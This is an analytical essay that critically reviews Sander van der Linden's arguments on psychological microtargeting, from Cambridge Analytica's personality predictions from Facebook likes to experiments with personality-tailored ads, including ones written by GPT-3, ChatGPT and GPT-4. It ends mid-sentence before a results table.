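# Sander van der Linden on psychological microtargeting, Cambridge Analytica and AI-personalized persuasion

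## Cambridge Analytica and the prediction of personality from Facebook likes, 2012 to 2020

Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. For example, a campaign might write to gun owners about gun laws and to parents about schools. Psychological targeting is microtargeting based on inferred traits such as personality, so that an anxious voter and a calm one see different advertisements for the same candidate. Campaign firms call it psychographic targeting. The traits are usually the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a matter of degree, and most people score near the middle.

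Sander van der Linden is a social psychologist who directs the University of Cambridge's Social Decision-Making Laboratory and studies how misinformation influences people and how they can learn to resist it, according to the university's page *Professor Sander van der Linden*. In his book *Foolproof* (2023), he argues that political messages matched to personality can shift votes. Since 2024, he has argued that generative AI removes the main practical obstacle to sending them.

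Psychological microtargeting matters in an election only if someone can predict personality from online traces, and if a tailored message persuades people better than a good message sent to everyone, by enough to change how they vote. Van der Linden starts with the Cambridge Analytica affair, which offers decent evidence about prediction but almost none about persuasion or votes.

### The conversation in the pub

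In August 2016 van der Linden was about to take up his post at Cambridge when Aleksandr Kogan, a colleague he had never met, offered to show him and his wife around town. They ended the day in a pub. According to van der Linden in *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, an excerpt from the seventh chapter of *Foolproof*, Kogan said he hoped to predict personality from people's traces on social media and was going into consultancy. When van der Linden mentioned his own surveys on climate change, Kogan wondered why he bothered with them and offered to sell him millions of opinions predicted from Facebook profiles and likes. Van der Linden declined, and Kogan then told him that the models weren't very accurate anyway.

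By then Kogan had already sold such predictions to SCL Elections, part of the British group that traded mainly as Cambridge Analytica. Kogan (2018) described the arrangement to a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*. In the summer of 2014 the survey company Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people, at three or four dollars each, to answer a questionnaire and log in to Facebook through Kogan's app. The app copied each person's name, birth date, location, gender and likes, along with the same details for every friend whose privacy settings allowed it. Kogan's company, Global Science Research (GSR), could compare respondents' likes with their questionnaire answers and use the pattern to score their friends.

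Van der Linden writes that Kogan made worldwide headlines "a few months later", but it was about nineteen months later, in March 2018, that The Observer published the account of Christopher Wylie, a whistleblower and former SCL contractor. The project had also been in the news before the pub meeting. In December 2015 The Guardian reported that Cambridge researchers had gathered psychological profiles from tens of millions of people, mostly without their permission. That story survives in syndication as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz using firm that harvested data on millions of unwitting Facebook users*. The same day, Leswing (2015) named Kogan in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*. Van der Linden stresses that Kogan admitted the weakness of his models "long before all of this became public knowledge", which is true of the 2018 scandal, but the project itself was already public. I think the admission would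 carry more weight if Kogan had made it before the sale fell through.

 It does fit what he told colleagues and Parliament later.

Van der Linden writes that Kogan allegedly sold the firm data on 87 million individuals. According to Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), that figure is Facebook's upper estimate of how many people worldwide the app collected data about. The data that reached SCL covered about 30 million registered American voters. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Kogan explained that the version of the app he used for SCL was called the GSR app, and that This Is Your Digital Life was a later version with a couple of hundred users. The ICO, like nearly everyone, uses the later name for the whole enterprise, and the difference matters little.

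David Stillwell, a Cambridge psychologist, ran an earlier Facebook app called myPersonality, which gave people their scores on psychological tests and asked them to share their profile data for research. About six million people used it. Kogan introduced Wylie to Stillwell and his collaborator Michal Kosinski. According to van der Linden, the two backed out when they learned that the firm would not fund academic research. Kogan agrees that Stillwell refused to sell the myPersonality data because he had promised users it was for academic purposes. But Kogan says the two then offered to supply predictions from their own models, and that SCL dropped them when they asked for $500,000. Kogan had a reputation to defend and van der Linden was writing about colleagues, so neither is a neutral witness. In both accounts, Kogan went on to build his own version of a published method, so van der Linden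 uses the published work to judge how good Kogan's models could have been.

### How likes became predictions

Van der Linden notes that Facebook itself filed a patent in 2012 on inferring users' personality from their communications and using it for targeting. The study that made the idea famous was *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It compiled every page that 58,466 American volunteers from myPersonality had liked. The median was 68 likes per person, but a minority of heavy users raised the average to 170.

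The researchers put the data in a table with a row for each person, a column for each of 55,814 pages, a 1 wherever a person had liked a page, and a 0 everywhere else. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to reduce the columns to 100 components, each roughly a pattern of pages that the same people tend to like. They then fitted ordinary regressions to predict each characteristic from the components, and checked the results on people they had left out of the fitting. The informative likes often had no obvious connection to what they predicted. Liking "Curly Fries" was associated with high intelligence, and fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

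The main results were 93 percent for telling men from women, 95 percent for telling African Americans from white Americans, 85 percent for Democrats and Republicans, and 88 percent for gay and heterosexual men. These figures are areas under the receiver-operating characteristic curve (AUC). For gender, this means that if one man and one woman are picked at random, the model's scores will correctly identify which is which 93 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Van der Linden reports the figures as accuracy, as in predicting "your gender with 93 percent accuracy", which most readers will wrongly take to mean that the model classifies 93 people in 100 correctly.

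Classifying one person alone is harder than comparing two. If the scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 93 percent means that about 85 percent of people are classified correctly, and the AUC of 85 percent for politics means about 77 percent are. Members of small groups are even harder to identify reliably. Only 4.3 percent of the men in the sample counted as gay, so even with an AUC of 88 percent, many of the men such a model flagged would be heterosexual.

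Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations between predicted and measured personality scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. Van der Linden lists agreeableness at 0.30 and conscientiousness at 0.29 but leaves out neuroticism, which was about 0.3. A correlation of 0.40 means that the two sets of scores share 16 percent of their variance, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out. The researchers emphasized openness, for which likes were nearly as informative as taking the test again. This was partly because the test had only 20 questions for all five traits, and the openness scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50.

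Later work has found similar numbers. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion across many kinds of digital traces.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, compared predictions from likes with the judgments of Facebook friends. It used 86,220 volunteers and a longer questionnaire of 100 items. The predictions correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, and the friends' judgments at 0.49. The University of Cambridge announced that the model needed ten likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user at the time had about 227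 likes, too few to match a spouse. Van der Linden finds the match with spouses "pretty scary". The result is real, but the study measured accuracy against how people describe themselves on a questionnaire. Other people are only fair at guessing that, so a model can beat them and still make a good deal of error.

### What "67–73 percent" means

Van der Linden calls correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 relatively small. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, he converts them into "an accuracy rate of about 67–73 percent". He does not give his method, but he probably used a common textbook conversion, which produces exactly the same figures.

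The conversion first turns the correlation r into a distance between two groups, say introverts and extraverts, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.30 this gives d = 0.63, and for r = 0.40 it gives d = 0.87. The chance that a randomly chosen extravert gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen introvert is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. This comes to 0.67 for the lower correlation and 0.73 for the higher one. It is the same pairwise measure as the AUC and has the same drawback, because a campaign doesn't meet its voters in pairs of one extravert and one introvert.

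A campaign with two versions of an advertisement has to put each voter in one half or the other. If actual and predicted scores both follow bell curves, the share of people who land in the correct half of a trait is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 60 percent for r = 0.30 and 63 percent for r = 0.40. Coin-flipping gives 50. So out of every 100 voters, a campaign using such a model would send about 40 the version written for the opposite type, although many of those would be people near the middle for whom the label means little anyway.

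In a March 2018 email to colleagues, printed in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*, Kogan put the correlation for his scores at around 0.3 for all five traits. He told Parliament that the scores were right on all five traits for about 1 percent of people and wrong on all five for about 6 percent. That sounds far worse because it takes five correct predictions to be right about a person, but a correlation of 0.3 could produce similar figures. Kogan doesn't explain how he counted, but suppose he sorted people into low, middle and high thirds on each trait. A prediction would then hit the right third about 42 percent of the time. If the traits are independent, all five predictions would be right for 1.3 percent of people and all five wrong for 6.6 percent, compared with 0.4 and 13 percent for guessing.

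He also argued that the scores were less accurate than assuming everyone is average, so that using them "could realistically only hurt" a campaign. He was right about the accuracy. Predictions from a weak model normally cluster near the average, but Kogan had stretched his out to look more realistic. At r = 0.3, this makes the typical squared error about 40 percent larger than if he had predicted the average for everyone. But it doesn't follow that using the scores would hurt a campaign. To decide who gets the advertisement for extraverts, a campaign only needs to rank people, and stretching the scores doesn't change the ranking.

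### What the firm did for Cruz, Trump and Brexit

Ted Cruz's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination paid Cambridge Analytica more than $5.8 million, according to federal records cited by The Texas Tribune (2018). Former campaign staff interviewed by Kroll (2018) for *Cloak and Data* were scathing about the firm. It had promised them an all-in-one campaign program called Ripon, but in August 2015 one of its consultants admitted that Ripon did not exist. The campaign did use the firm's psychological data in Iowa, which Cruz won, but by then his officials were reducing the firm's role. After Cruz dropped out, the firm went to work for Donald Trump. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, liked to show audiences one persuadable voter his methods had identified, a man low in neuroticism whom he presented as an Iowan but who lived in North Carolina.

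The best evidence on what happened to the data comes from the ICO, which seized or obtained 700 terabytes of material and closed its investigation in October 2020. SCL had matched Kogan's records to its existing files on American voters by name, birth date and location. It then used machine learning, mostly with free and widely used software libraries, to add scores for partisanship and other things and to group similar people to target with advertising. The ICO thought the models' accuracy on new people "was likely much lower" than on those used to build them. It also found that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public statements. The ICO suspected that some of the data played a part in the 2016 presidential campaign, but it could not determine which data were used or in which advertisements.

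The firm's own statements are of little help. Nix told Parliament that it had not used Kogan's data. Kogan called this claim a fabrication, and Wylie disputed it in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* by pointing to the contract. MIT Technology Review reported that by April 2018 the company was describing its results from the data as "just above random guessing". The company had earlier benefited from boasting, but by then it benefited from playing down its results.

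Van der Linden writes that the firm "possibly" served the Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. The ICO found that it had done limited work for Leave.EU, one of the campaign groups, on the UK Independence Party's membership data. The ICO also concluded that Kogan's data could not have played any part, because the records SCL received covered American voters. Vote Leave, the official campaign, hired AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had built software for SCL and worked closely with it, but the ICO found that AggregateIQ had used Vote Leave's own data and Facebook's ordinary tools. Byline Times (2020) objected that newspapers had treated the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as clearing the Leave campaigns in general. That is a fair complaint about the coverage, since the ICO had fined both Vote Leave and Leave.EU, but it is not evidence that Kogan's personality scores were used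 in the referendum.

The misuse of data is thoroughly documented. Kogan's app took the details of millions of people who had never agreed to it, and the ICO later found copies across servers and private Gmail accounts. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty in Britain. A court fined SCL £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO order, and Nix was banned from serving as a company director for seven years.

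No comparable record exists for votes. In 2018 Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, told Quartz that the firm's claim to effectiveness was "largely unproven", and that nobody could test it afterwards because the data and algorithms had changed. He said campaigns mostly reinforce and mobilise people who already agree with them. Matthew Hindman, in an article Mumbrella republished as *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*, concluded from Kogan's figures that the model worked about as well as targeting by race, age and gender, and that personality was a modest part of it. The political scientist Kevin Munger told Clarke (2020), in *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, that many in his field had long thought the firm was "snake oil".

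Contrary to the general view, Kosinski called psychological targeting an effective tool of mass persuasion in Andrews (2018), *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*. He based this on experiments with product advertisements, which did not involve Cambridge Analytica or an election. Testing whether the firm changed any votes would have required withholding its advertisements from a random group of voters and comparing them with the rest, and the ICO reported no such comparison.

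## Foolproof's case that targeting works, and the objections to its evidence, 2017 to 2023

Van der Linden also gives great weight to the product advertisements behind Kosinski's claim. He accepts that a correlation between likes and personality doesn't show that an advertisement matched to personality changes what anyone does. For evidence that it does, *Foolproof* relies on three experiments: a cosmetics campaign on Facebook, a study of British voters who had wanted to stay in the European Union, and a test on an imitation social network in the Netherlands. All three used matched messages, written for the recipient's own level of a trait, and two compared them with mismatched messages, written for the opposite level.

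### The beauty advertisements

Facebook let advertisers target people who had liked particular pages, but not people with particular personalities. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, therefore used likes as a stand-in for personality. They used the myPersonality data to calculate the average personality of each page's fans, then picked ten pages at each extreme. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" indicated introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion.

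For a week they ran real advertisements for a British beauty retailer, aimed at women. The extraverted version showed a woman dancing, with the line "Dance like nobody is watching (but they totally are)". The introverted version showed a woman doing her make-up alone, with "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Both audiences got both kinds. The campaign reached 3.1 million people, and 390 purchases followed:

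| Audience | Introverted ad | Extraverted ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 121 purchases (159 per million reached) | 62 purchases (81 per million) |
| Extraverts | 90 purchases (114 per million) | 117 purchases (144 per million) |

Van der Linden writes that extraverts were 50 percent more likely to buy if the advertisement was correctly targeted, "117 versus 62 purchases". But 117 is 89 percent more than 62, or 77 percent more after adjusting for the slightly different numbers of people reached. The comparison is also between the wrong groups, since the 62 purchases came from introverts who saw the extraverted ad. Extraverts who saw the introverted ad made 90 purchases, so matching raised the extraverts' purchase rate by 26 percent. The 50 percent figure is rounded down from 54 percent, which is how much better the two matched combinations did than the two mismatched ones when pooled. Andrews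 had reported it that way in 2018.

Matching made no difference to clicks in this campaign, but it did in the second experiment, which advertised a crossword app to people high and low in openness. Matched ads brought 31 percent more installs than mismatched ones, but the gain came from people low in openness, who installed the app more often after seeing the ad that told them to "settle in with an all-time favorite". People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the ad meant for the other group (0.54 percent against 0.48), though a difference that small could be due to chance.

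The third experiment promoted a bubble-shooting game to an audience the researchers had inferred was introverted on average. An ad about winding down after a hard day brought about 15 percent more installs than the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" ad. Because this experiment used an ordinary ad for comparison, it is more useful to a campaign than the other two experiments. But it tested only one audience, so the new ad could simply have been better regardless of personality. Matz and colleagues report a further check in their appendix that suggests this was not the whole explanation.

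### Accuracy against reach

Van der Linden finds the beauty result convincing partly because the researchers sorted people by a single like. Matz and colleagues call their estimates conservative for the same reason. He also recognizes that the results may be optimistic because the team chose the two traits that likes predict best. In a simulation he found in the technical appendix, weakly informative likes correctly classified people as high or low on a trait 58 percent of the time, and strongly informative ones close to 70 percent. The figure reached as high as 82 percent for openness, but only about 61 percent for agreeableness.

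An advertiser can target people more precisely by requiring several likes instead of one, but each added requirement shrinks the audience. A few million people might like a page about parties, but fewer also like "I like to meet new people", and fewer still like both of those and Lady Gaga. The researchers estimated that an advertiser could require eight likes and still reach about 6 million people. That is plenty for selling cosmetics but less useful to a campaign that needs undecided voters in a few districts, because most of the 6 million will live elsewhere or have already decided. Van der Linden concedes that nobody can target hundreds of millions of people at once with the highest precision.

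### The Brexit arguments

Van der Linden acknowledges that voting is different from buying make-up: "converting votes is a lot harder than converting clicks". His first political evidence is a study by his Cambridge colleague Lee de-Wit. By his account, about 400 Remain supporters read arguments for leaving the European Union, framed for people either high or low on a personality trait. They found the arguments more credible when the framing matched their own personality, and became more likely to vote for a party that used those arguments.

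The published study reads rather differently from van der Linden's account, starting with its title. In *Evidence of Psychological Targeting but not Psychological Tailoring in Political Persuasion*, Walker, O'Neill and de-Wit (2020) divided "microtargeting" into targeting, which meant choosing people who are likely to be receptive, and tailoring, which meant rewording the message to suit them. They ran one study on moral values with 398 Remain supporters and one on personality with 395. Van der Linden describes the second.

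In the study, each person filled in a questionnaire on conscientiousness and openness, and the researchers assigned them to whichever trait they scored most extremely on. Everyone then read one untailored argument and three written for people high on that trait. A conscientious reader, for example, might see an article claiming that immigration causes "disorder". No arguments were written for people low on the trait. If tailoring works, the gap between high and low scorers should be wider for the tailored arguments than for the untailored one.

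The gap was somewhat wider for conscientiousness. People high in the trait rated the tailored arguments 0.30 to 0.39 standard deviations higher than people low in it did, depending on the question, and the untailored argument only 0.07 to 0.16 higher. But the difference between those gaps fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). People high and low in openness did not differ reliably in how they rated the tailored arguments. Walker and colleagues thought the conscientiousness result was worth testing on a larger sample, which seems right. Van der Linden's summary fits the conscientiousness result but leaves out the one for openness.

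The study of moral values gave much larger effects, but they suggest that tailoring wasn't the cause. Remain supporters who valued loyalty highly were far more open to Leave arguments than those who didn't, by 0.89 to 1.58 standard deviations. They were also far more open to the untailored argument, and rewording it had no measurable additional effect. One of the journal's reviewers, Pierce Ekstrom, suggested that people who value loyalty may simply be more conservative, in which case the result might mean only that moderates are easier to persuade. A campaign could find moderates without psychological profiling. In the summary of a talk at the University of Cambridge, De-Wit wrote only that targeted messages are "sometimes" rated as more persuasive.

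### The Dutch social network

Van der Linden relies most on a 2020 experiment by Brahim Zarouali, Tom Dobber and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. They built a site that looked like Facebook and told participants that they were testing a new network for the university. Participants filled in a profile and wrote a little about themselves, and from the text an algorithm classified 75 of the initial 230 as introverts and 81 as extraverts. These participants then saw an ad for the Dutch green party in their feed, worded for either introverts or extraverts ("bring out the hero in you" was for extraverts), and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to vote for the party.

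According to van der Linden, voting intentions were about 35 percent higher when the ad matched. He gives no starting value, so the gain in points depends on the mismatched group's average. If that average was 3, the matched group's was about 4.05, a gain of about one point. Averages of 2.5 and 3.5 would give gains of about 0.9 and 1.2. Points are the better unit here because the percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the one-point gain would be more than 50 percent. The 35 percent figure also doesn't mean that 35 percent more people would vote for the party.

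A difference of one point out of seven would still be a very large effect for a single advertisement, but the estimate is imprecise. If 78 people saw a matched ad and 78 saw a mismatched one, and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about half a point either way.

The team also tested two versions of a fake ad for the VVD, the main right-wing party, according to DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020). Extraverts preferred a cheerful version, which described Dutch security as better than ever, and introverts preferred a gloomy one, which described it as at risk. The ads made opposite claims as well as differing in tone, and voters could notice the contradiction if a party ran both. Dobber did not expect such methods to move a VVD member to the greens, but he thought they could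 be "the final push" for someone already close to a choice.

Van der Linden calls the green party result "clear causal evidence" that targeting voters in this way works, at least on a "semirealistic" social network. He adds that people can't reasonably defend themselves against targeting they don't know about, though the experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* suggest that knowing about it isn't enough either.

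The qualification about the setting is fair, but "clear" is too strong for a study of 156 people that measured a stated intention. Other small studies have had mixed results. In *Inside the Voter's Mind*, Krotzek (2019) gave 199 Americans a personality test and then showed them a political ad. Matching the ad to their personality improved their feelings toward the candidate but did not significantly change how likely they were to vote for the candidate. *The effects of trait-based personalization in social media advertising* reports that matching Facebook ads for phones and soft drinks to personality had limited effects and did not consistently change what people thought of the products.

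*Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024), a Dutch follow-up, bears more directly on what a campaign could do. Its experiment compared rational and emotional party ads among 280 people, with preregistered hypotheses. Matching ads to personality worked when the researchers sorted people by their questionnaire answers, but had no significant effect when an algorithm sorted them. The second result is more relevant to campaigns, which usually have only the algorithm, though a sample of 280 could easily miss a small effect.

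### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that the Facebook campaigns did not randomly assign people to ads, as a proper experiment would. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience saw each ad, favouring those it predicted would respond. The introverts who saw the introverted ad may therefore already have been keener shoppers than the introverts who saw the extraverted one. *The A-B Test Deception* treats this as a general flaw in advertising experiments that use the platforms' own tools, since the software delivers each ad to a different mix of users.

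In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies, but thought this very unlikely to explain their own results. The pattern of purchases gives them some support. If Facebook had merely found keener shoppers for one of the ads, that ad should have sold better to both audiences, but each audience bought more after seeing the ad matched to it. To produce this pattern without any persuasion, Facebook's software would have had to find keener buyers for the matched ad in both audiences. This is possible because the software learns separately who responds to each ad, so the objection weakens the result but does not refute it. The distinction may not matter to an advertiser, since the sales are real either way, but it matters to van der Linden because he wants to know whether the message persuades.

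### Matched compared with what?

Even if the difference between matched and mismatched ads is entirely real, it doesn't show whether targeting is worthwhile, because no campaign would deliberately send everyone the wrong ad. Without targeting, a campaign would send everyone the best single ad.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Half the voters are extraverts and half are introverts. Ad E raises support by 4 points among extraverts and 2 among introverts, while ad I raises it by 1 and 3. Matched ads gain 3.5 points on average and mismatched ads 1.5, so in an experiment comparing them, matching would appear to more than double the effect. But sending ad E to everyone gains 3 points, so the advantage of tailoring over the best single message is half a point.

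Even that assumes perfect sorting. If the campaign puts a share *p* of each group in the right box, targeting gains

3.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 2*p*

At 60 percent accuracy, roughly what Kogan's correlations of 0.3 imply, this comes to 2.7 points, and the campaign would have done better to send ad E to everyone. Targeting breaks even at 75 percent. The break-even accuracy is higher if the wrong ad puts people off, and Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, cites research by Hersh and Schaffner which found that mistargeting loses votes. If ad I lost a point among extraverts instead of gaining one, targeting would need 83 percent accuracy to break even.

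A sensible campaign, though, would send ad E by default and switch to ad I only for people who are at least 75 percent likely to be introverts. On average, this would never do worse than sending everyone ad E. But with bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual personality, only about 1.6 percent of voters would get ad I. At a correlation of 0.4, about 6 percent would. This is van der Linden's trade-off between accuracy and reach, and very little of the half point would remain.

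The beauty campaign allows the same comparison with real numbers, which already include the errors of sorting people by a single like. Matched ads led to 151 purchases per million people reached, mismatched ads to 98, and the introverted ad, shown to both audiences, to 136. Matching therefore beat the best single ad by about 11 percent, or 15 purchases per million, while the published comparison of matched with mismatched ads gives 54 percent. All of that 11 percent comes from extraverts buying more after the extraverted ad (117 purchases against 90), and with numbers this small, the true difference for them could be anywhere from 4 percent fewer purchases to 66 percent more. For the crossword app, matching had no advantage, because the ad for people low in openness did best with both groups.

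Ben Tappin and colleagues made the right comparison directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, published in 2023, the same year as *Foolproof*. They showed survey participants a set of political ads, used machine learning to work out which ad persuaded which kind of person most, and then tested this strategy on new people against alternatives that included the best single ad. When all the ads addressed the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70 percent more persuasive. Sceptics should take that gain seriously, but it showed up mainly on one of the two policies in the study, and it was smaller when the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to talk about.

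Tappin and colleagues also found no evidence that using more than one characteristic at a time helped. Their results support van der Linden's belief that microtargeting can beat a good general message, but suggest that a campaign may get the benefit from something as simple as party membership, without detailed profiles. The gain also depended on testing the ads first. Matz and colleagues and the Dutch team instead wrote their ads from a theory of what introverts and extraverts like, which can go wrong, as it did with the crossword ads.

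### Whether campaigns change votes at all

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman raise a more basic doubt in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). They pooled 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and not others, and the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. They then ran nine more, mostly on personal contact such as door-to-door canvassing, and the average was again zero. Contact long before election day sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded before they voted.

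If an ordinary message gains nothing, one that works 50 percent better also gains nothing. This makes it hard to extend the Dutch experiment's result to elections, because its participants rated their intentions in the same study in which they saw the ad, and Kalla and Broockman found that early gains of this kind tend to disappear. But their research did not directly test psychological targeting. Few of the campaigns they studied did anything like it, and an average effect of zero can hide a small group of voters who are persuaded.

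Van der Linden makes much the same argument. He grants that traditional campaigns may have struggled to persuade voters, but says social media can now help find the individuals most open to persuasion. The best support for him comes from the sceptics. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a group that canvasses voters at their doors, ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters its conversations persuaded. Those voters stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, choosing whom to visit this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. That is a very large effect by the standards of the field, and Working America achieved it by measuring who changed their minds, without guessing anyone's personality.

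## Generative AI and the cost of tailored messages, 2024 to early 2025

Experiments like Working America's take money and staff, and writing a different message for each group of voters adds to the cost. In a January 2024 WIRED article, *AI-Generated Fake News Is Coming to an Election Near You*, van der Linden argued that the labour of producing hundreds of variants of a message had held microtargeting back, and that AI now made them cheap.

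This is a claim about cost, and it leaves open how many people each message persuades. A campaign gains from adding a tailored version of an ad when

*n* × *g* × *v* > *c*

where *n* is the number of people who would get it, *g* is the extra share of them it persuades compared with the general ad, *v* is what one more persuaded person is worth to the campaign, and *c* is the cost of writing and testing the version. As *c* falls, it becomes worthwhile to write for smaller groups, and eventually for single people. But if tailored ads persuade no better than the general one, *g* is zero, and even a free version gains nothing.

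Van der Linden's own data in the article don't bear on *g*. His laboratory had used AI to help write false headlines, and in April 2023 YouGov showed 1,516 Americans ten of them mixed with ten genuine ones. He reports that 41 percent thought a headline about toxins in vaccines was real, and 46 percent thought the same of one about officials manipulating stock prices. (YouGov's full *Misinformation Susceptibility poll results* give 42 percent for the vaccine headline.) Everyone saw the same headlines, so the poll measured belief in untailored falsehoods. It also included no false headlines written without AI for comparison, and because respondents chose between "real" and "fake", random guessing would have produced "real" half the time.

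### Ads rewritten for personality

More relevant evidence appeared the same month. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether people find ads more persuasive when the ads match their openness, and whether a large language model could produce such ads automatically. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations.

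The first two studies used real ads. The researchers chose ten from a pool of 1,552 political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain, and a program scored how much each ad's text would appeal to people high in openness. In one study 440 people, and in the other 804, rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 on six questions and then filled in an openness questionnaire. The researchers defined the mismatch between a person and an ad as

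mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(ad's openness)|

where *z* is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second.

For the other two studies, with about 800 people each, GPT-3 and then ChatGPT rewrote the ads. The prompt defined openness and asked for one version to appeal to people high in it and another for people low in it. The team gave an example in the Scientific American article *Political Ads Tailored to Voters' Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*. The original ad called for vaccines to be available everywhere and asked readers to tell Boris Johnson to act. The high-openness version began "Experience the extraordinary", while the low-openness version recommended "the traditional approach".

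By the scoring program's measure, ChatGPT's high and low versions differed by about half a standard deviation on average, and GPT-3's barely differed. The researchers kept the ten pairs from each model that differed most and showed each participant one randomly chosen version from each pair. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 points for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

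So software could turn one ad into variants and check them without a copywriter, as van der Linden's argument requires. But matching had less than half the effect with ChatGPT's ads that it had with the real ones, possibly because the later test was better controlled. The real ads differed in subject as well as style, and people high in openness tend to be more liberal, so some of the first result could come from people preferring causes they already supported. ChatGPT's versions started from the same ad, though the rewriting sometimes changed the request too. The low-openness vaccine ad included a call for readers to get vaccinated themselves, which the original did not.

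### 2,500 to 11,000 in every 100,000

Simchon and colleagues call their effects "rather small" but argue that they add up. In their simulation of 100,000 ratings, reducing the mismatch from its median to zero raised the number of ratings above 3, the midpoint of the scale, by 2,490. Going from the worst possible match to the best raised it by 11,405.

A rough calculation comes close to both figures. If people's and ads' openness scores follow unrelated bell curves, the median mismatch is 0.95 standard deviations. At 0.08 points per standard deviation, removing it raises the average rating by 0.076 points. In a follow-up by the same group, ratings on a similar scale averaged about 2.75 with a standard deviation of about 1.26. With that spread, raising every rating by a small amount carries about 0.31 of the sample past the midpoint per point of increase:

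0.95 × 0.08 × 0.31 ≈ 0.024

That is about 2,400 people in 100,000. An extreme mismatch of 4.4 standard deviations gives about 11,000.

The 0.08 coefficient comes from the real Facebook ads. With the 0.03 coefficient for ChatGPT's ads, the same calculation gives about 900 and 4,100. The article does not state which coefficient the researchers used, but only the coefficients for the real ads give results close to the published figures. The estimate is therefore probably for ads that ChatGPT did not write.

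Van der Linden has used it as an estimate for AI. In *Disinformation threatens global elections* (February 2024), van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky wrote that large language models could craft microtargeted ads at scale and that "at least several thousand" of every 100,000 people targeted could be persuaded. In *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict* (2025), Lavie-Driver and van der Linden gave the range as roughly 2,500 to 11,000 and called it meaningful because small margins often decide elections.

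"Persuaded" here means only that a simulated rating of an ad passed the midpoint. The follow-up's scale included whether people liked the ad and whether they would click on its link. Nobody measured whether the ads changed participants' votes or their views on the issue. Simchon and colleagues defend the ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. However, Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that studies using such ratings find much larger effects than studies that measure attitudes afterwards, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with.

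The higher number also compares a perfectly matched ad with the worst one a person could get, a choice campaigns hardly ever face, so the two numbers are not the ends of a range of uncertainty. Both are calculated as if the campaign knew everyone's openness exactly. If it predicted openness from likes, with the 0.43 correlation that Kosinski and colleagues found, it could cut the median mismatch by 36 percent at best, while sending everyone a single ad aimed at average openness would cut it by 29 percent. On these assumptions, the advantage of tailoring is about 170 people in 100,000, and "persuaded" still means only that they rated an ad more highly.

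### GPT-4 with and without a profile

*The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, also tested messages that ChatGPT had tailored to personality. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages were more influential than ChatGPT's non-personalized messages, both for consumer products and for appeals about climate change. ChatGPT often wrote the personalized messages from one short prompt naming a trait.

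A much larger experiment gave a different answer. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation and party. For most of them, GPT-4 then used between one and nine of these facts to write a 200-word argument on one of four political issues while they waited. Others received an argument written without any personal facts, an argument tailored to facts that weren't theirs, or no argument at all. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with no message:

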